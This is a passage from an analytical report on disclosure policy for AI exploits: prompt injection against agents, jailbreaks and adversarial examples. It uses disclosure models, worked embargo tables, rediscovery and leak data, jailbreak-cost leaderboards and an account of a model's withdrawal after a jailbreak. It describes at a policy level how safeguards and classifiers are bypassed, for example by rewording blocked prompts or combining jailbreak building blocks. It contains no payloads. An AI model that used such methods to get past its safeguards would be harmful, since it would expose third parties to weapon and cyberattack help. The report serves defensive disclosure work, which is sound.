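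| Prompt injection, hosted product | A way to get text to the agent | By copying text, though it may need rework | Central, often partial | Remove permissions |

A teenager could steal a Kia or copy a master key, so low skill alone does not explain the Kia thefts. Copying a master key first required a key to the building, while the vulnerable cars were parked on the street and anyone could recognise them. A car thief also benefits immediately. Most burglars have easier ways into an office than filing keys, so the lock method added less to what they could already do.

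The skill needed to use an exploit can fall after publication, once others package it into tools. Recovering Megamos keys took specialists, but someone who buys a finished device does not need to understand the cipher, and police forces use checkm8 without having written it. A finder's judgment that an exploit is too difficult for ordinary criminals may therefore hold only at the time of publication. Much of this packaging is unnecessary for prompt injection, because the payload is text that a reader can paste.

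Prompt injection also gives attackers easy access. They can reach an email assistant from another country, try again after a failure and send the same message to many people. On those two variables, a simple, reliable payload is more like the Kia videos than checkm8. The main difference from the Kia case is how repairs reach users. Eight million drivers had to visit a dealer, whereas a vendor can change a hosted product for everyone at once, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak, and keep changing it as attackers adapt.

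That advantage exists only if the vendor has an effective change to make. It also shrinks when deployers run the agent themselves and keep it at an old version, as many teams did with the GitHub coding agents. The closest AI equivalent of the Kia thefts would be a payload that anyone can paste into a document to attack a widely used agent whose vendor has only a weak mitigation. The self-copying attack on Copilot for Word has some of these features, though nobody has yet reported criminals using it.

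## Can an embargo reduce harm when no patch is coming?

The Megamos researchers held back their paper for two years, and most of the affected cars still had the weak cipher when they published it. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers have modeled when such a delay is worthwhile. Most of their models describe ordinary software, so they rest on assumptions about patches that may not hold for prompt injection.

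### Three models and their assumptions about patches

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, treat publication as a deadline. A body such as CERT/CC decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. A faster patch costs the vendor more, but the vendor bears only part of the losses its customers suffer in the meantime. In simplified form, the vendor chooses a patch date $\tau$ to minimise

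$$C(\tau) + \lambda L(\tau, T),$$

where $C$ is the cost of the patch, $L$ is the customers' losses, $T$ is the publication date and $\lambda$ is the share of the losses that falls on the vendor. Society bears all of the losses, so a vendor left to itself usually patches too late. An earlier $T$ makes each further week without a patch more expensive, which pushes the vendor to hurry.

The model assumes that the vendor can develop a patch if it spends enough, that spending more produces the patch sooner, and that customers who install it stop incurring losses. If no patch is possible, the deadline can't bring one sooner, and $T$ only determines when the extra attacks begin. A deadline can still push a vendor to release a mitigation sooner, but the pressure is weaker because a mitigation removes only part of the losses.

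*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) tries to reconcile the programmers' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the wartime slogan that loose lips sink ships. Swire, a legal scholar, ranks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, using only high or low, which Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls "semi-mathematical". The first slogan holds when disclosure mainly helps defenders, and the second when it mainly helps attackers. A disclosure that helps both a great deal calls for some form of information sharing, and one that helps neither much belongs in the public domain. In these terms, the existence of prompt injection is in the public domain, while a new exploit chain may help both sides considerably.

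Swire also explains that secrecy often fails for software because it works best against a first attack, and poorly when attackers can easily try again and learn from each attempt. Anyone with an account on a commercial AI product can test an injection there repeatedly. An attacker who targets a company's private agent learns much less from a failure, so secrecy should protect that agent for longer.

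Swire describes the case for openness as resting on two assumptions, that disclosure improves the design of defences and that it spreads them to others. He expects one or both to fail fairly often. The first is doubtful for prompt injection, because publishing another exploit may not bring anyone closer to a general fix. Whether the second holds depends on the product. Swire argues that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many users and no hierarchy that can put defences in place for them. The vendor of a hosted product can put some defences in place for its users by changing the model or how links are displayed, but each deployer has to remove its own agent's permissions.

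Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn AI researchers against borrowing conclusions from computer security. They wrote after the dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages for fear of misuse. OpenAI called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, and people who released similar models in full also appealed to computer security norms. Shevlane and Dafoe think disclosure often works for software because vendors can write a patch within weeks, the patch fully resolves the flaw, and updates spread it automatically. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits, such as recognising a chief executive by his voice on the phone, which are much harder to change. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

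The vendor of a hosted agent can change it for everyone at once, as with other software, but prompt injection is a weakness "baked into the fundamentals of the system", which Shevlane and Dafoe list as one reason a solution may be unavailable. They treat whether a solution exists and how easily it spreads as separate questions. Microsoft found a fix for EchoLeak and could distribute it easily. When deployers install an agent themselves, a fix may exist but spread slowly.

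### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 deployers use an agent, and a finder wants to minimise compromises over the next 52 weeks. Before publication, each deployer has a 0.01% risk of compromise per week, or one compromise a week across all deployers. Publication raises the risk to 0.05%, or five compromises a week. Four weeks later, 40% of deployers have fully protected themselves, which lowers the total to three a week.

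If attackers already know the exploit, the risk is 0.05% from the start and publication doesn't raise it. With no vendor repair, the expected numbers of compromises are:

| Finder's choice | Attackers did not know | Attackers already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 4×5 + 48×3 = 164 | 4×5 + 48×3 = 164 |
| Publish after 13 weeks | 13×1 + 4×5 + 35×3 = 138 | 13×5 + 4×5 + 35×3 = 190 |
| Never publish | 52×1 = 52 | 52×5 = 260 |

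The 13-week embargo prevents 26 compromises if attackers did not already know the exploit, and causes 26 if they did. A finder who thinks the two equally likely should be indifferent between publishing now and waiting 13 weeks. But in this example, waiting 13 weeks is never the best of the three choices. Never publishing gives the fewest expected compromises if the chance that attackers already know is below about 54%, and publishing now does if the chance is higher. Publication is no safer in week 13 than in week 1, so a reason to wait 13 weeks is also a reason to keep waiting.

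Now suppose that, whatever the finder does, the vendor makes a repair at the end of week 13 that cuts the remaining risk by 80%. The repair could be a change to one repairable link or a better-trained model. Weekly compromises then fall from five to one, from three to 0.6, and from one to 0.2.

| Finder's choice | Attackers did not know | Attackers already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 4×5 + 9×3 + 39×0.6 ≈ 70 | 4×5 + 9×3 + 39×0.6 ≈ 70 |
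| Publish after 13 weeks | 13×1 + 4×1 + 35×0.6 = 38 | 13×5 + 4×1 + 35×0.6 = 90 |
| Never publish | 13×1 + 39×0.2 ≈ 21 | 13×5 + 39×1 = 104 |

The embargo now prevents about 32 compromises if attackers did not already know the exploit and causes about 20 if they did, so it is better than immediate publication unless the chance that they know is above 62%. Even a partial repair can have this effect if it arrives near the end of the embargo and removes a good part of the risk that publication would add.

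If attackers did not already know of the exploit, never publishing still results in the fewest compromises, partly because the example assumes that an exploit can stay secret for a year and counts only one exploit. Deployers who remove a permission also protect themselves against other exploits. Without a repair, publishing now causes 112 more compromises than never publishing in that case. Publication protects 4,000 deployers for 48 weeks, so it would make up the difference if the same precaution also protected each deployer from other exploits with a combined weekly risk of about 0.06%, slightly more than the weekly risk from this exploit after publication.

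### The long-run rule

Let $p_0$ be the weekly risk before publication, $p_1$ the risk to an unprotected deployer afterwards, and $m$ the share of deployers who protect themselves. Once they have done so, the average risk is $(1-m)p_1$. Publication lowers harm in the long run when this is less than $p_0$:

$$(1-m)\,p_1 < p_0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{p_1}{p_0} < \frac{1}{1-m}.$$

This rearranges the earlier condition on deployers' responses. With $m$ at 40%, the limit is $1/0.6$, or about 1.67, so publication reduces the total risk if it raises the risk to unprotected deployers by less than two thirds. In the example, publication multiplies that risk by five if attackers did not already know about the exploit, so 80% of deployers would have to act for it to break even. If attackers already knew, publication leaves the risk to unprotected deployers unchanged and helps as soon as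 any deployer acts.

The rule ignores the first few weeks, when attackers have the exploit and deployers have not yet reacted. In the 52-week example, counting four such weeks lowers the limit from 1.67 to about 1.59. These weeks matter more if the vendor will soon replace the product, because deployers then have less time to benefit from their precautions.

A vendor's repair does not change the limit if it cuts the risk by the same percentage before and after publication. It does reduce the number of compromises, which is why the totals in the second table are closer together.

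### Independent rediscovery

Attackers who do not already know an exploit may find it during an embargo. If they find it after $w$ weeks and immediately use it as much as they would after publication, a 13-week embargo without a repair leads to $190 - 4w$ compromises. It therefore beats immediate publication only if the secret lasts more than six and a half weeks. With the repair, the total is $90 - 4w$, and the secret has to last about five weeks. Keeping the exploit secret for the whole year without a repair is worthwhile only if attackers take more than 24 weeks to find it.

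In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) measured how often different people find the same flaw in ordinary software by looking for duplicate reports among more than 2,600 vulnerabilities. They found a rediscovery rate of 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. Andy Ozment's earlier study of Microsoft's bulletins found a rate of just under 8%. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Some of that clustering may occur only because people stop reporting a flaw once the vendor has fixed it.

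Such figures depend on what counts as a duplicate. Herr and colleagues published rates for Chrome and Firefox in July 2017, then lowered them by about three percentage points in October. Many of the apparent duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's automated testing software or from one person reporting the same flaw several times.

Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, studied a private stock of exploits and found less overlap. According to The Intercept (2017), other people found about 6% of the flaws in a typical year and 40% over 14 years. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected that RAND could count only discoveries that became public. Criminals and spies who find a flaw keep quiet, so the true rate could be much higher. The same objection applies to Herr and colleagues, whose duplicates come from people who reported what they found.

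Taken at face value, these rates would favour an embargo. In the example, an embargo is worthwhile even without a repair until the chance of rediscovery reaches 50%, and 13% is well below that. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* makes a related point with a game between vendors, users and a hacker, in which disclosure means releasing an update. Disclosure can be the best policy there only when searching for an unknown flaw costs the hacker little.

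AI tools have made it much easier to search for flaws. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, told an online shop in April 2026 about a flaw that let customers pay nothing, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. According to new Linux kernel documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often find the same bug with AI on the same day. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the Go programming language, concludes that embargoes matter much less than they did because attackers can use their own language model to find the flaw. Valsorda adds that attackers probably also struggle to tell real flaws from false ones, which gives defenders some time.

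In these examples, people point similar tools at the same software, and many of the flaws are in code anyone can read. A hosted agent's code is usually secret, but an attacker can still try injections on the agent. There seems to be no comparable count for prompt injection. Prompt injection itself and GPT-Red's unusual attack type were each discovered independently, but two cases are too few to give a rate.

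Ablon, Herr and colleagues point out in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that a low rediscovery rate can mean that flaws are hard to find, or that there are so many that two people seldom find the same one. In the second case, disclosing one flaw gives only modest protection. Both readings are possible for prompt injection. Two attackers may never write the same payload, yet each may easily write one that works. The finder of a payload therefore needs to estimate how soon attackers will find any other that works as well. Rediscovery of the particular route matters more for an exploit chain that depends on one forgotten Teams service.

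A researcher may also argue that someone else will publish soon anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this from the decision and ask what would happen if everyone in the field followed the same policy, since otherwise each researcher can excuse publication by pointing to the others. That is a good reason to agree on a common practice, but it is less helpful to a researcher who knows that another team will publish next week, because staying silent would then prevent very little harm.

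### Leaks

An embargo can also end because somebody talks. In October 2026 the PHP Foundation, which supports a programming language used by many websites, privately warned several organisations about two critical flaws found with AI tools. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that a consultant posted about the flaws on Hacker News, a discussion site, after a contact told him there was no embargo, as her own contact had told her. Others leaked the news too, and the foundation announced the flaws a day earlier than planned. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects many more disclosures that involve several parties, because people using AI to find flaws are examining the same widely used code.

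The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of people who know. If each of 50 recipients has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. The chance may be much lower if only the finder and one vendor's security team know. An embargo on a flaw in one hosted assistant should therefore be less likely to leak than one on a pattern like IDEsaster, which affected many companies' products.

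A leak can help attackers even if it doesn't include the exploit. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, before the patch was public. An attacker who hears a rumour that a particular assistant leaks data through images might similarly learn where to aim an automated tool, but would have less to work with without the source code.

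The Linux flaw Dirty Frag shows how a fix can reveal the vulnerability it repairs. Hyunwoo Kim had agreed to an embargo until 12 May 2026, but someone else disclosed the flaw on 7 May, before full patches were ready. The Decoder treats this as independent discovery, though the person who disclosed it told ITNews (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*) that he had spotted the flaw in a public change to the code, without using AI, and had never agreed to an embargo. Vendors of hosted AI products can change their systems without publishing the code, so they are less exposed to this kind of leak.

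A leak exposes users for only a few days if a patch is that close, but if no patch is coming, the exposure may last until deployers protect themselves. They can't do that if the leak reaches only attackers. In the example, this means five compromises a week with nobody protected, the worst rate in either table. Once a finder learns that attackers have the exploit, keeping it secret has little benefit unless a repair is very close.

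### Pressure on the vendor

In the example, the vendor finishes its repair in week 13 whether or not the finder publishes. Arora and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, since a vendor that bears only part of the harm will tend to delay until publication makes waiting worse for the vendor itself. Cline, for instance, did not remove its vulnerable agent until the day Khan published.

Suppose the embargo relaxes the vendor so much that it finishes the repair at the end of week 26, while immediate publication would have made it finish by week 13. If attackers did not know the exploit, the embargo now leads to

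$$13\times1 + 4\times5 + 9\times3 + 26\times0.6 \approx 76$$

compromises, compared with 70 if the finder publishes now. A vendor's delay can therefore cancel the benefit of secrecy even when attackers know nothing. But publication has to speed up the repair a great deal to justify itself when the vendor was already working steadily. If the vendor would otherwise finish in week 13, immediate publication beats the embargo only if it brings the repair forward to within about nine days.

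Pressuring a vendor is useful only if it can do something about the problem. Under a deadline, a vendor may stop displaying outside images, but it still won't have a general way to separate instructions from data. The deadline could also encourage it to block the reported payload and announce a fix, which is the false assurance Bargury complains about. In an extension of Arora and colleagues' model where the vendor chooses the quality of its patch, a longer embargo does not always lead to a better patch.

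### How little anyone knows about the numbers

The risk before publication is especially hard to estimate because it depends on attacks that nobody has reported. An attack like ShadowLeak may leave no trace in the victim's records, so the absence of known attacks doesn't show that attackers are unaware of the exploit. The increase in risk after publication is also uncertain, since Google's search for published prompts did not cover private email. There is even less evidence on what share of deployers protect themselves.

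Modest changes to these numbers can reverse the answer. If publication raises the weekly risk from 0.01% to 0.015% instead of 0.05%, publishing now leads to $4\times1.5 + 48\times0.9$, or about 49 compromises, slightly fewer than the 52 from never publishing. What Google found is compatible with either weekly risk after publication, because a search of the public web can't distinguish 0.015% from 0.05%.

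A finder can learn more about the particular exploit than about attackers in general. The vendor can say whether it plans a repair and search its logs for earlier use, and the finder can test how easily an ordinary AI model produces a substitute exploit. These answers can change during an embargo. If the vendor misses its repair date or somebody else reports the same exploit chain, further secrecy becomes less worthwhile.

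## Is the answer different for jailbreaks and adversarial examples?

Publishing a prompt injection can reduce harm because deployers can respond by removing permissions from their agents. Publishing a jailbreak is less likely to help in this way because the attacker is the user. Someone who gets a model to help write malware or build a weapon will use the result against people who may never have heard of the model and have no settings to change.

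If no potential victim can act on a warning, then by the long-run rule, publication does net harm whenever it makes attacks any more common. A company that runs a public chatbot on someone else's model can still use the information to add a filter or change supplier, and a rival vendor can check whether the same technique works on its own models. But there are only a handful of leading vendors, so a finder can tell those vendors privately.

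A working jailbreak may also let people extract dangerous information before the vendor blocks it, and they keep that information after the block. If $h$ people a day extract instructions for a weapon after publication, and the vendor takes $T$ days to block the technique, then $hT$ people still have the instructions afterwards and can pass them on. A short embargo that lets the vendor block the technique before publication can therefore prevent harm that would last much longer than the embargo.

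Many jailbreaks do far less damage. For instance, Anthropic doesn't consider it a security risk when users get Claude to reveal its system prompt, and it publishes those prompts itself. Someone who finds a trick like that can publish it immediately.

The case for an embargo applies to serious jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, warn that if someone posts a powerful jailbreak on social media, bad actors could use it to harvest dangerous information before the vendor responds. (Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a research training programme, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models.) Bad actors do seem to be looking for jailbreaks, since the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains its members to jailbreak models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a limited embargo, after which the finder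 can publish. They also want policymakers and the public to be told that a jailbreak exists once it is safe to do so. The public needs that information, but not the prompt, to judge a vendor's safeguards.

### Blocking one technique and ending the class

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's embargo depends on their claim that a company that learns about a jailbreak can usually fix it. But they report that Google has called disclosure programmes the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They presumably mean a family of similar techniques rather than jailbreaking in general.

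Both sides can be right, because a vendor can often block a particular technique within weeks, but users will still find others. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new block for one jailbreak and also says that making any model fully robust is "probably impossible". Google's point is a weak reason to refuse reports about individual jailbreaks, although it is a good reason not to promise an end to jailbreaks altogether.

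A block works better against prompts that closely resemble the one it was made to stop. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report for FAR.AI, expected prompts copied word for word from public sources to work poorly, because vendors block exact attacks that circulate widely. They instead wrote new prompts using the mechanisms from those sources, and many of them worked. As with prompt injections, a finder should therefore test reworded versions before ending an embargo.

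An embargo also needs a vendor that will accept the report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper told xAI about a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests. He included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleve write that xAI (now SpaceXAI), Google DeepMind and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that yield help with weapons, but only from researchers they have accepted, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars researchers from disclosing even flaws that the company has resolved, unless it consents to publication. Secrecy without an end date goes well beyond an embargo because it continues after the vendor has blocked the technique, which removes the main reason for silence.

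CERT/CC's guidance that a finder may go public when a vendor refuses to act works poorly for a jailbreak that yields weapon instructions, because posting the prompt would pressure the vendor but put strangers at risk. The finder can instead apply some of the same pressure by publishing the date of the report and the lack of a response, as Barton-Cooper did, or can give the details to a body that shares them with a restricted group.

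### What it costs to break different models

FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 support the claim that vendors can do a good deal about jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can combine into more than 100 million attacks. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. The researchers tried all 1,500 on four leading models, using requests for help with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They first tested each attack on eight requests in each of five areas, then tested those that did well on larger sets. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to succeed on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area.

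| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The estimated costs of jailbreaking AI models in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), differ more than a hundredfold. The lowest is $24, for a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 that covers only cyberattacks. Another estimate, $14,000, is a statistical lower bound because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak from which to calculate a price. The estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they show how the models compare rather than what a criminal would pay.

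The zeros are less reassuring than they look because Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which are often the most powerful kind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so at least one exists outside FAR.AI's sample. The other numbers may be too low, because the automatic grader missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample and counted only about 2% of the failures as successes. The grader did not check whether the dangerous answers were accurate.

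FAR.AI concludes that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology". That fits the attacks in the test, but it goes too far if it means that a vendor can choose to be safe from every jailbreak. The two strongest vendors had spent more than a year adding layers of filters and monitors, and FAR.AI says other developers could do the same. Gleave heads FAR.AI, so the test results are not independent support for his article. He does seem to have changed his mind because of the evidence, since *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, introduces him as pessimistic about such defences until recently.

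Even a determined effort to fix jailbreaks can work in only some areas. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 did the same as Grok 4.3 or worse.

Two of these results bear directly on publication. The first is that about 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's, although both used the same building blocks. Anyone can find many of those building blocks with a quick search, but knowing which ones to combine makes a novice far more dangerous. Publishing a ranking of effective combinations may therefore help attackers a lot, even if it contains no new building blocks.

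The second is that one vendor's fix may protect only its own users. If a jailbreak works on several models, publishing it once the first vendor has blocked it gives attackers a method that works on the others. The embargo should last until every affected vendor has had time to respond. However, attackers can already look for a model that is easier to jailbreak, so keeping a jailbreak of a well-defended model secret matters mainly when that model can do something dangerous that the easier ones can't.

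### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 was largely about whether a jailbreak had given users anything they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which it described as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The two share one underlying model, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests.

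Soon after the release, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator posted on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. His screenshots showed answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Anthropic also said Pliny had bypassed the model's own refusals but not the classifiers. The company was judging its own product, and the article cites no outside expert who checked its claims.

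Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had meanwhile found a different technique and had not made it public. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called US officials on the evening of 11 June and shared a report on the technique. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those working at Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Axios and Anthropic trace the order to Amazon's finding rather than to Pliny's post.

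Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases of leading models. Researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration code.

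Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had used the model as ordinary defenders should be able to. Anthropic had given her the report, so the vendor chose this outside reader. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the finding as isolated, and said the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

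The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that the rare answers it misses are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says that CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. In its post, Anthropic does not give the number of attempts behind the 99% figure or say how the classifier handles variations, so the figure is good evidence that Anthropic blocked this technique but weak evidence that it would block the next one. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

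The repair took less than three weeks, well within a normal embargo, which supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim about individual jailbreaks. Yet private reporting did not keep the damage small. If Anthropic is right about the other models, attackers would have gained almost nothing from the technique. The response to it took the model away from all its users, including people using it to secure software. Because the report was private, those users could not judge whether the order made sense. The usual case for coordinated disclosure assumes that the recipient of a private report will repair the product, but a government can also withdraw it.

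### Grading a jailbreak's severity

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level comes from adding its scores on four criteria, each of which also helps the person who found it estimate the effects of publishing it.

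Capability gain measures how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. It is close to what this report calls attacker uplift. If the score is zero, the grading stops and the jailbreak is classed as informational. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. This would have been a severe jailbreak in December 2021, when the flaw was new, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak with no capability gain can be published with little danger.

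Breadth is how many different targets or tasks the technique works on. Publishing a broad technique helps many kinds of attacker, and the finder can't easily predict how they will use it. A narrow technique may still be dangerous if its single use is bad enough, and the draft allows assessors to raise the level in that case.

The third criterion, ease of weaponisation, is how easily an attacker can use the technique once they know it. Publishing an attack that needs only one prompt gives almost every reader a working attack, whereas most readers will fail with a technique that takes long and skilled prompting, at least until someone packages it into a tool.

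Publication directly changes only the discoverability score, which is zero if a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential and the maximum if the technique is public. A finder can therefore grade a jailbreak both ways and see how much publication raises its level. If the technique is already circulating, the two grades are the same and withholding it achieves little.

Assessors may also raise a jailbreak's level on this scale when no mitigation is likely soon. Bargury, by contrast, treats the lack of a fix for prompt injection as a reason to publish. The difference makes sense because the people a jailbreak might harm have no agent they could restrict to protect themselves.

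According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score at or near zero for capability gain, since every other model tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran the comparison and helped design the scale after the dispute, so this result is unsurprising. The scale also covers only cyberattacks, and none of its criteria measures how publication would benefit the public. A high level is a good reason to get the jailbreak blocked before publishing it, but doesn't show that the finder should never publish.

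The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a similar draft in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the draft also has four criteria, scored from zero to three, and gives the most weight to capability gain. The forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

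### Models that nobody can recall

Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic controls, so a new classifier reached every user at once. Anyone can download an open-weight model. Its developer can release a safer version later, but the old copies keep working, and their owners decide whether to replace them. Researchers who embargo an exploit after the model's release would be waiting for a repair that the developer can't make to those copies.

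Withholding a jailbreak also protects less when the model is open-weight. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can remove any outside filters and retrain the model to stop refusing, so a published jailbreak only saves them some work. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) examines GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete cyber exploits by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and none of them worked on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, though CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. If simple techniques already work that often, one more published jailbreak for GLM-5.3 would make little difference.

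A jailbreak found on an open-weight model may also work on a hosted one. If it does, the researcher should tell the hosted model's vendor before publishing. FAR.AI's expert did not tailor the attacks to any particular model, yet hundreds of them worked on Grok or Gemini. Reporting a flaw in an open-weight model is most useful before the model's release, when the developer can still delay it.

Open models like GLM-5.3 also make it less valuable to keep some jailbreaks of hosted models secret. Once anyone can download a model that builds exploits, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a hosted model adds less to what attackers can do. This applies only to abilities that the open model has. A jailbreak that unlocked Mythos 5's full abilities in Fable 5 might still give attackers much more.

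Prompt injection against open-weight models is different because the person running the model is the potential victim. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays a December 2026 TechCrunch report, gives results from Gray Swan's tracker. Within 15 attacks, hidden instructions compromised Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and Google's hosted Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time. A company that runs Nemotron on its own servers gets no automatic fix from Nvidia, so it has to rely on limiting what the model can reach.

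### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example might be a stop sign with a few added marks that make a car's camera system mistake it for another sign, or a malicious file with a small change that gets it past a virus scanner. Unlike a jailbreak, an adversarial example usually targets a system that someone else relies on, and that person or company can often prepare for the attack. A carmaker can check the camera's reading against a map, and an office can use a second scanner.

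In March 2020 CERT/CC published a vulnerability note, VU#425163, on this whole class of weakness. CERT/CC warned that attackers can force arbitrary errors from classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its mistakes. Such notes normally cover flaws in particular products, but this one covered a weakness in the method itself, for which CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution.

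An embargo would have made no sense. Researchers had been publishing adversarial examples for years, and no single vendor owned the training method or could replace it. Organisations that used classifiers could act on the warning, if only by relying on them less. The note also contained no ready-made input that attackers could use against a particular product. An altered file that gets past one company's virus scanner is different, because criminals could use it immediately and the company can retrain its scanner. The finder should report it to the company privately first, even though this class of vulnerability has been public for years.

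The same reasoning applies to part of the jailbreak problem, because the classifiers that guard Fable 5 are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Anthropic acknowledges that users can sometimes trick them with unusual prompts. CERT/CC's general warning about classifiers, published six years before Fable 5's release, therefore applies to the model too, and repeating it doesn't help anyone attack the model. Anyone who finds a prompt that gets past the classifiers and obtains help with a serious cyberattack should report it to Anthropic first, because the people at risk depend on Anthropic to retrain the classifiers.

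## How much of an exploit should be published, and when?

A finder can publish anything from a general warning, such as CERT/CC's note on classifiers, to a ready-made attack. The table compares seven levels of disclosure for a prompt injection against a product that many organisations have deployed.

| What the finder publishes | What a deployer gains | What an attacker gains | Can others check the claim? |
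|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about the class | Little, if the class is already known | Nothing new | Yes, from earlier work |
| Architecture and affected permissions | Which access to remove | Which product and route to try | Partly, by testing the route |
| Success rates | How urgent the problem is | Which target is weakest | Not without the prompts |
| Redacted demonstration | Evidence to show managers | The order of the steps | No, they have to trust the finder |
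| Detection rules | A way to search logs and block copies | A way to test disguised versions | The rule, but not the exploit |
| Payloads on request | A test of its own defences, if the finder agrees | Little, unless a recipient leaks them | Only approved people |
| Working code | The same test, without asking | A ready-made attack | Anyone can |

### What each level gives away

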